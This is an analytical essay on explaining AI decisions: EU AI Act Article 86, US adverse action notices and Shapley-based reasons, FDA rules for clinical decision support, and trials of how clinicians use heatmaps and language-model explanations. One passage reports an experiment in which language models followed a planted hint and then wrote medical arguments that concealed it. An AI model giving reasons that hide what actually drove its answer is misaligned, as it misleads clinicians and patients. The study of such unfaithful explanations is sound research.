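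Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not define a main element. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan because of a model's score and a missing payslip. The deployer could argue that these were the main elements and that it has no duty to explain the score. This reading would suit many deployers, but it would defeat the article's purpose wherever the score practically settles the decision. In those cases, the main elements should include whatever determined the score.

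Article 86 of the EU AI Act, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device comes under a different annex, so a patient may have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a sepsis alarm. Annex III does list systems for emergency patient triage, however, and a lawyer could argue about which description fits the alarm. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR covers fully automated refusals, so Article 86 applies mainly to decisions that a person makes with the help of a model.

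The starting date of the right in Article 86 is uncertain. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 86, but the starting date isn't in that article. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Those duties are in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the postponement covers only Chapter III, the right began on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A deployer could argue that Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and that the right can't apply to any system until those rules do.

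### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to explain credit refusals since 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The applicant receives an *adverse action notice* that gives the "principal reasons" for the decision.

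Under the regulation and its official interpretation, a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed its internal standards or scored too low. The reasons it gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was one of those reasons, the notice has to include it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the regulator's sample form doesn't list the real reason, the lender can't tick the nearest one instead.

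Under Babic and Cohen's distinction, these are motivating reasons, so a respectable reason that played no part in the refusal does not satisfy the rule. But the interpretation does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is acceptable without any indication of how long would have been enough. A short list of the right factors is enough to meet the wording, without a counterfactual.

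The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, applied these rules to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB described post-hoc methods as approximations whose accuracy the lender must be able to validate, and added that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. That description is too broad, since exact Shapley values and counterfactuals don't approximate the model. The validation requirement is still sound, because a lender that relies on any such method should be able to show what its output accurately describes.

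On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, observes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice did not question what any of the documents said. The withdrawal had little legal effect. It left the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation unchanged, and the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes a circular as a statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on outsiders.

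Liput (2026) then reported in a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that the CFPB had issued a successor, Circular 2026-03, on 5 May 2026. According to Liput, the circular holds lenders that use machine-learning models fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. But the recent actions on the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page include rules of 22 April and 1 May 2026 and no circular, and no entry in its *Recent updates* has a matching title. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells access to legal texts, lists 2024-07 as the last circular in the series.

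The absence is not conclusive, because the updates page may not list circulars, and the compliance company Ncontracts reports that the bureau began removing thousands of pages from its site in May. But Liput's description closely resembles the 2022 circular, whose number differs by one digit, so a mix-up seems the most likely explanation. A lender that acted on the column would not be harmed, because the duty it describes is in Regulation B anyway.

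### How a bank turns Shapley values into reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe how lenders choose the principal reasons for denying credit, but its official interpretation gives two example methods. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those at or just above the passing score. Both methods suit traditional credit scorecards.

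Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for more complex models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the bank first groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, so several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history". It then chooses a reference profile, an applicant it would approve. The model's score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. The bank calculates each factor's Shapley value, with the reference profile as the baseline, and lists the factors with the largest values in the notice.

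For a scorecard, Shapley values give the same answer as the official examples if the reference profile earns the average number of points on every factor. The score is a sum, so each Shapley value is the number of points by which the applicant falls short of the average on that factor. The procedure is therefore a natural extension of existing practice, and the two can give different answers only when factors interact.

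An invented lender shows what can happen then. Let D be 1 for high debts, M be 1 for missed payments and H be 1 for a short credit history, with 0 for the reference profile in each case. The model's score is

s = −5.5 + 3 × max(D, M) + 1.2H,

and the lender refuses anyone who scores above −2, which corresponds to a default risk of about 12 per cent. An applicant with all three problems scores −1.3, so the lender refuses her. High debts and missed payments can each add the 3 points, but only once between them, so their Shapley values are 1.5 each. The short history always adds 1.2. If the notice has room for two reasons, it will name debts and missed payments.

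| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.3 | refused |
| Debts at the reference value | −1.3 | refused |
| Missed payments at the reference value | −1.3 | refused |
| Credit history at the reference value | −2.5 | approved |
| Debts and missed payments both at the reference value | −4.3 | approved |

An applicant who read the notice might spend a year paying off her debts, and the lender would refuse her again on the same score. The notice omits the one change that would have been enough by itself for approval. The short history was also the only factor necessary for a refusal, since an applicant with only the other two problems scores −2.5.

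Whether this notice breaks the law depends on what makes a reason principal. The notice is correct if reasons are ranked by how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant and the reference profile. But it omits the most important reason if the test is whether the applicant would still have been refused without that factor. Regulation B does not specify which test applies. Naming a third reason would solve the problem here, but in a model with forty factors, the notice could still omit a decisive factor that ranked fifth.

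Shanklin and colleagues make the bank's choice explicit by rewriting it as a test of faithfulness. Write N for a notice that names k factors, and G for a group of factors switched back to their reference values. The bank's procedure picks the notice with the highest

correlation between s(x) − s(x with G switched back) and |N ∩ G| / k,

where the fraction is the share of the notice's factors that are in G, and the groups come up with particular weights. A notice does well if large falls in the score tend to occur when many of its factors are in the group. For three factors, the six possible groups have equal weight. The notice that names debts and missed payments gets a correlation of 0.52, and either notice that includes the short history gets 0.34.

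The test rewards a notice for predicting how far the score falls, but it doesn't use the lender's cut-off. Switching debts and missed payments together lowers the score by 3, much more than approval requires, and the notice gets full credit for the excess. An applicant cares only about getting past the cut-off. A rule based on the smallest changes that lead to approval would put the short history first, but it would have the usual problems of counterfactuals, including ties and changes that no applicant can make.

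### A basis that a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet the conditions isn't banned, but it counts as a device and the FDA's usual rules apply.

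The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. So that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, the agency looks for plain-language information on the software's required inputs, its method, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical testing. Doctors should also be told about gaps in the patient's data, such as a missing test result. Most of this information describes the system and the evidence for it. A list of the factors that mattered most for one patient could be part of the basis but would not be enough.

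The test works well for software that recommends an antibiotic because the patient has a certain infection and a published guideline names that drug. The doctor can read the guideline and check that the patient has the infection. With a neural network, a doctor who sees "high lactate, low blood pressure" on the panel can look up both values and decide whether they suggest sepsis. She can then review the medical case for the recommendation, but the panel gives her no way to review how the network combined forty measurements.

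This may be acceptable for the FDA's purpose, because the doctor is supposed to reach her own conclusion. In Babic and Cohen's terms, a good normative reason is enough, whereas a US lender has to give the motivating one. But the test could favour an unfaithful record. The imaginary sepsis model relied on the hour of a blood test, so a faithful panel would give the doctor no medical basis to review. If the panel wrongly showed lactate, she could conduct a sensible review, but of something the model had ignored.

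The FDA also does not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review an explanation. A sepsis alarm is a standard example, and it would still be regulated even with an excellent explanation panel beside it.

### Why short lists appeal, and what they are good for

The appeal of a short list of reasons is partly historical. Lenders used scorecards for decades, and the factors with the fewest points explain most of a scorecard's decision. Lenders kept the same form of notice when their models changed. A list also reveals little about a company's model, so trade secrets are seldom an obstacle. An official can quickly see whether a notice exists and whether its reasons are specific, but needs access to the model to check that the reasons are true. Brevity is also partly a legal requirement, since the Court of Justice rejected long records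 as unintelligible and, according to Regulation B's official interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.

Lists of reasons serve some of the law's purposes much better than others, and they are best at exposing errors. In its report on the 1976 amendments, which the 2022 circular quotes, the US Senate hoped that applicants would be able "to rectify the mistake" when a lender had acted on wrong information. Someone who has never been bankrupt and reads "recent bankruptcy" on a notice knows at once that her file is wrong and can act on it. A list of four reasons can still miss an error in the fifth. A full copy of the inputs would include that error, and people in the EU can get one under a separate part of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out.

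A decision is harder to contest when its facts are correct. The applicant has to argue that the rule is unreasonable or should not apply to her, and the reason "high debts" doesn't describe the rule. She would need to know the cut-off, or at least what change would have got her past it. The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying the data would help her learn this, but American rules allow explanations to leave out how a factor counted, which makes it harder.

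The Senate also expected notices to deter discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must state their reasons will be slower to act on bad ones. As Shanklin and colleagues note, this works mainly against direct discrimination, in which the lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. It is much less effective against the use of proxies, such as an address that reveals an applicant's race. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies. A notice that lists "rental history" is accurate and looks harmless, and an applicant who sees only that notice can't detect a pattern that appears only across many refusals.

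In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that narrowed what counts as discrimination under Regulation B. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, proxies now count as discrimination only if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. Even a faithful list of the factors behind a decision cannot show intention, though emails, design documents or a record of the inputs that developers tried and rejected might. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have challenged the rule in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), so it may not survive.

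An investigator trying to assign responsibility needs an ordinary log of the kind Article 12 describes. A list of factors is close to useless for this. If a patient gets worse during the sepsis alarm's six-hour silence, the log would show that the software suppressed an alarm even though her score was above the threshold, and the hospital can then find out who chose six hours. A panel that read "high lactate, low blood pressure" could accurately explain her score, but it would lead the inquiry to focus on the model, which had scored her correctly.

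## What clinicians want, and how explanations affect their decisions

After an accident, an investigator can use the logs instead of the panel. The nurse who gets the alarm has only minutes to act, and the panel may be the only explanation she has for it. Whether the panel helps depends on what she wants from it and how she uses it when the model is wrong.

### What clinicians ask for

In early research on diagnostic programs, clinicians valued a program's ability to explain its decisions above any other feature, according to *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator. In more recent studies, clinicians wanted the reasoning particularly when a recommendation clashed with their own expectations. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*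 (Holm, 2023) takes another motive from a 2019 study by Tonekaboni and colleagues: clinicians feel they can't justify a decision that relies on AI unless they know why the system produced its output.

Some clinicians worry more about errors they can't see. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants raised the danger of AI that is wrong but appears certain. A consultant surgeon said a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, for instance in a hesitant voice or a question the doctor forgot to ask, while an AI system may give a wrong answer with confidence. For this surgeon, a useful explanation would make a wrong answer easier to recognize.

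Clinicians who see explanations often say they like them. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, 20 participants rated the usefulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps at least three out of five. Six rated it lower, citing cognitive bias and inaccurate explanations. The study counts a three as positive, although it is the middle of the scale.

Advice written for clinicians can prioritize other questions over explanations of individual scores. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether its developers studied similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is then accountable. None of the seven is about why the model gave a particular patient a particular score.

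A list of factors appeals to clinicians partly because it resembles how they justify their own conclusions. Alattal and colleagues point out that doctors explain how a disease works in general, which is like a global explanation, and defend a specific diagnosis by citing the patient's symptoms, test results and history, which is like a local one. A doctor who tells a colleague "I think it's sepsis, her lactate is high and her pressure is low" uses almost the same words as the panel. But if the colleague asks why high lactate points to sepsis, the doctor can answer from knowledge of the disease. The panel's list only connects the lactate value to a score, so readers have to supply any general explanation themselves.

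### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't keep up with the body's needs. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the problem.

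Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure each clinician's unaided accuracy. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Alongside the model's predictions, randomly chosen clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

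| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A clinician who recognised from the heatmap that the model was useless could have ignored it and kept an accuracy of about 73 per cent. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost, and that difference could be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial rules out a full recovery, but heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or slightly increased it.

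The trial shows that the heatmaps did little good, but it doesn't show that they did harm. With a biased model, the fall was 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Some later accounts make the result sound worse for explanations than it was. Afroogh and colleagues, for example, cite the 9.1-point fall when they argue that explanations can be counterproductive. They are right that the explanations failed to reveal the bias.

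The heatmaps in this trial should have been easy to use. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice. Ambiguity about which feature of the lung the model had used therefore can't explain why they didn't. Perhaps the clinicians read the prediction and hardly looked at the map, or saw that bones were highlighted and did not realise what this implied about the model. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

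The biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy mostly by lowering specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed illnesses the patients did not have. The study was a web survey of fairly young participants (median age 34), whose answers did not affect real patients. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have found the heatmaps more useful.

### Persuasion and judgment

An explanation can raise average accuracy just by making people follow advice more often. Let r be the share of cases in which the model is right and the doctor alone would be wrong, and w the share in which the model is wrong and the doctor alone would be right. If an explanation makes doctors who would have kept their own answer switch to the model's answer in a further fraction d of both kinds of case, accuracy changes by

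d × (r − w).

With a good model, r might be 15 per cent and w 5 per cent. If d is 0.2, accuracy rises by 2 points, even though the explanation does not help doctors tell good advice from bad. If a biased model has an r of 5 per cent and a w of 25 per cent, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 4 points.

A study that tests only correct advice can't show whether explanations help clinicians judge the advice or just persuade them to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but it acknowledges that all its advice was correct, so explanations that merely sounded convincing would also have raised accuracy. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both the standard and the biased models. Persuasion alone would have lowered accuracy with the biased models,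 though both differences were small and uncertain.

Another way to test whether explanations persuade clinicians without informing their judgment is to keep the advice the same and falsify the reasons. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers showed physicians a recommended insulin dose and a list of factors with secretly shuffled contributions. If physicians were reading such lists critically, the shuffling should have made them more doubtful. The test covered only 10 cases, too few to settle the matter.

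### What later studies add

In most studies of other specialties, the prediction affects clinicians much more than the explanation does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last gain, of 0.8 points, was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in that order.

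The review rated only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals did better than LIME and another scoring method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not clinicians, so the result is only weak evidence about what might work in a hospital.

Wrong advice can do more damage than it did in the respiratory failure trial. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the ratings were wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct answers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and very experienced radiologists' share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

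Less experienced clinicians may also gain the most from explanations, as they did in a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). Experts in that study did not benefit significantly. The clinicians whom explanations help most when the model is right are therefore likely to be the most easily misled when it is wrong. Asking them how much they trust the system may not reveal this, because an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice could still rely on it.

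In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI, and their diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the model's error, but 81 of the 93 had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 had changed from right to wrong, which is 0.2 per cent of all assisted readings.

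However, the same figures show that at least 31 per cent of the correct diagnoses exposed to a wrong prediction changed to match it. Twelve changed this way, and in another 27 readings the pathologist did not match the model's error. The unaided diagnosis in those 27 may or may not have been right, so at most 39 of the 120 can have been right without AI. The total harm was small because the model was rarely wrong. If it became less accurate at another hospital, these figures give no reason to expect that the pathologists would reliably catch its errors.

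The pilot study that Alattal and colleagues' group evaluated is more favourable to explanations. Clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy both rose overall with local explanations, but the group also worried about over-reliance on the AI's suggestions. The formula above predicts both findings for a persuasive explanation of a mostly accurate model.

A model can instead withhold doubtful predictions, as COMPOSER does when it labels a case "indeterminate". *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure. The 125 clinicians who saw all of an inaccurate model's predictions were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the 134 who saw a version that sometimes abstained. But when the model abstained, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, possibly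 because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Doctors have to interpret a heatmap, but a language model can write out a full medical argument. Trials so far suggest that this helps doctors on average but doesn't make them good at catching the model's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnoses improved whether the doctor or the AI gave the first opinion. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues also found an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects varied widely and there was a substantial risk of publication bias, the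 tendency for favourable results to be published more often.

In both the 2025 and 2026 trials, doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. If they could tell from its written reasons which answers to reject, they should have done better. This is only indirect evidence that they couldn't, because they may also have rejected some correct answers. The trials also can't show what the reasons add, because GPT-4 gives its answers and reasons together.

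Umerenkov and colleagues, whom *AI Consilium* also cites, found that explanations written by language models can themselves influence whether clinicians accept advice. Acceptance is useful only if the advice is good, and *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites evidence that wrong recommendations from a language model can affect even medically trained people who know about AI. A language model's explanation may also leave out what produced its answer. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, models followed a planted hint and then gave medical arguments for the answer it suggested. Such text would give a doctor no visible sign of the hint, whereas a biased heatmap can show the problem through brightly highlighted bones.

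Agreement between doctor and machine can also be misleading. *What's the Difference?* describes a pathology study in which an AI estimate of the share of tumour tissue happened to match the pathologist's mistaken estimate and reinforced the error. The researchers called this "false confirmation" and found, surprisingly, that time pressure weakened it. Plausible reasons shown beside the AI estimate would probably make such agreement more convincing, but the study did not test that.

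### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can check whether a heatmap marks where they see disease. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues, which compared seven heatmap methods for ten conditions commonly found on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each condition on the test images. Three others did the same independently, to show how closely experts' outlines match.

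The main measure was

intersection over union = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A more lenient measure asked only whether the hottest point on the map fell inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average it was 24 per cent worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29 per cent worse on the hottest point. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76 per cent worse. It beat the radiologists on two conditions, and its maps tended to be more accurate when the model was more confident.

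Poor overlap has at least two possible causes. The model may have relied on something other than the disease, in which case a heatmap that misses the disease is accurate. Or the model may have used the right area and the heatmap method drew it badly. Both can also happen together. Because the overlap score is low in every case, a hospital that misjudges the cause could discard a good model or keep one that relies on hospital tags.

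The results for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, suggest that low overlap is often due to the map. The model detected these devices very well, but the overlap was only 0.16. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to outline thin objects. If a tube is a fifth as wide as a grid cell, a map that marks exactly the cells the tube crosses will have an overlap of only about 0.2. Saporta and colleagues found more generally that overlap was worse for small or irregular shapes. These results don't prove that the model looked at the tubes, since it could have inferred them from other signs that a patient was very ill.

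High overlap would not prove faithfulness either, because it measures agreement with an expert's view of the disease. The same objection applies when developers ask clinicians to rate heatmaps. For *PulmoX-Net*, a lung X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the rating doesn't cover misclassified images, where a doctor most needs a warning.

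### How explanations helped expose a shortcut

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 from X-rays but relied partly on letters and image edges. Heatmaps helped reveal this serious fault, but they were only one part of a longer investigation.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers first tested their models on new data, saw performance fall, and then looked for the reason. They used saliency maps, which also highlighted the patient's diaphragm, according to the Allen School (2021). They trained generative networks to transform images, which showed the features a model used to distinguish positive from negative X-rays. They also edited images by hand to test specific suspicions. They audited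 hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

These researchers and the clinicians in the respiratory failure trial both saw heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the lungs. But the researchers already knew that something was wrong, and they could compare many images and rerun the model on altered ones. The clinicians had only a few cases, no reason to suspect the model and no way to test it. This difference supports giving explanation tools to developers and auditors much more strongly than it supports putting a heatmap beside every prediction on a ward.

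The shortcut probably harmed few patients. One of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, but DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test.

### The feeling of understanding

People may not question an explanation because it makes them feel they understand the model. Rozenblit and Keil found a similar effect, called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people overrated their understanding of everyday devices and lowered their ratings once they had to explain how the devices worked. One likely cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together.

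*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Shapley explanations have this effect. The participants were 40 people guided by a moderator and 107 online workers, not clinicians. They saw tables of 16 loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how much each of seven features had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could load new examples and try invented applicants. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

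| Average rating after | Guided (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | | 4.33 |
| exploring the Shapley explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's confidence, but participants could not use the model's logic very well. They got 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight test questions right, where guessing would have given 1.86. The online group ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation.

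Only the guided group became significantly less confident when they had to write an explanation, as people had in the original psychology experiments. The online group lost confidence only after learning their scores, which might lower anyone's rating. They had also rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they saw any Shapley values, so the explanations added to an overconfidence that was probably already there. Chromik and colleagues did not test participants before showing them the explanations, which may also have somewhat improved their real understanding.

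Clinicians know far more about lactate than online workers know about loans, but their knowledge is about patients, not the model. A nurse who sees "lactate 0.5, blood pressure 0.5" could feel she understands the two-sign alarm and still wrongly expect high lactate alone to produce half the output.

### Validation before explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that medicine should not rely on explanations of individual predictions. They accepted that explanation methods are useful for studying a model across many cases. But according to Holm, they think the way to justify using a black box on patients is "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible. In their view, developers should show that the system improves patients' health and doesn't disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

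One of their reasons is what Holm calls the *interpretability gap*. A heatmap doesn't show which feature of the bright area mattered, so the clinician guesses. If an area with pneumonia is bright, she will probably assume that the model detected the pneumonia, because people tend to confirm what they already believe. Another reason, which Babic and colleagues also give, is an analogy with drugs. If randomised trials can justify prescribing a drug that nobody fully understands, they could justify using an opaque model too.

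McCradden and Stedman extended this position to the law in 2024. According to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, they hold that a good clinical decision must serve the goals of care and be legally defensible. In their view, neither requires an explanation of the individual prediction. A reasonable decision has historically rested on all the evidence and resources the clinician has, considered in light of the patient's situation and wishes. An AI output is one piece of that evidence, and the doctor should ask what it adds to the rest. Stedman warns that giving the output more weight than that draws attention away from the patient.

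On this view, a doctor who gives antibiotics after an alarm would defend the decision by citing her examination, the laboratory results and the patient's history. Adding that the panel listed lactate would help little, because the lactate result is already in the chart. An explanation could even hurt her defence. If a heatmap had highlighted bones and she had followed the prediction, the patient's lawyer might ask why she ignored a visible warning.

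McCradden also says that explanations might nudge clinicians towards less accurate decisions when the AI is wrong. The respiratory failure trial doesn't support that claim, since clinicians using the biased model were no less accurate with heatmaps than without them. Even without this effect, a law that makes explanations a condition of good practice would give false reassurance if they rarely help doctors to reject bad advice.

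### Replies from the defenders of explanation

Holm answers that validation may not be enough when doctor and patient decide together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right but not why this treatment is likely to work better for her than a less drastic one. Holm argues that the patient needs that explanation to make an informed choice, but limits the claim to shared decisions like this one.

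The example is persuasive about what the patient needs, but a post-hoc record might not provide it. If the system reported that her age and a gene variant had contributed most to the ranking, she would know what the model had used, but not how those facts make the operation more beneficial. A doctor would have to answer that from research on patients, though the record could at least help the doctor find the relevant research.

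In 2025, Cinà and colleagues defended explainable AI in medicine against seven criticisms. They agree that explanations can't replace clinical trials but see no need to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, often involve unrepresentative patients and can soon go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. The Covid-19 study supports this use, although in that case testing on new data first indicated a problem.

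They also reject the analogy with drugs. They think a complex AI tool is more like an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because using it safely takes some knowledge of how it works and how it can fail. Even so, a hospital could teach staff a sepsis model's typical faults without explaining each alarm.

Sometimes the best option is to use a simple model instead of a black box. Cinà and colleagues point out that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, and the British expert group's demonstration illustrates this. Alattal and colleagues used synthetic records of 10,000 people to predict heart attacks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.90, a neural network 0.80 and a random forest 0.96. On these scores, a hospital would have no reason to choose the neural network over logistic regression and then pay for explanations of it.

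Cinà and colleagues respond to the criticism that clinicians misread explanations by comparing explanations to p-values. Researchers often misuse p-values, they argue, but no one concludes that science should abandon significance tests. They recommend training clinicians. The comparison shows that misuse alone isn't enough reason to abandon explanations, but someone still has to show that trained clinicians reject more of a model's wrong predictions.

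Their strongest argument concerns monitoring. Clinicians who can read the reasons for individual predictions may notice and report a strange one, which could reveal a fault that affects many patients. Each reader can be much less reliable for this purpose than for protecting her own patient. Suppose a faulty update made every COMPOSER alert cite the hour of a blood test, and only one nurse in twenty found this odd enough to report. The panel would not protect most patients. But at about 235 alerts a month, the hospital would receive about 12 reports in the first month, provided that the panel was faithful enough to show the hour and someone was collecting the reports.
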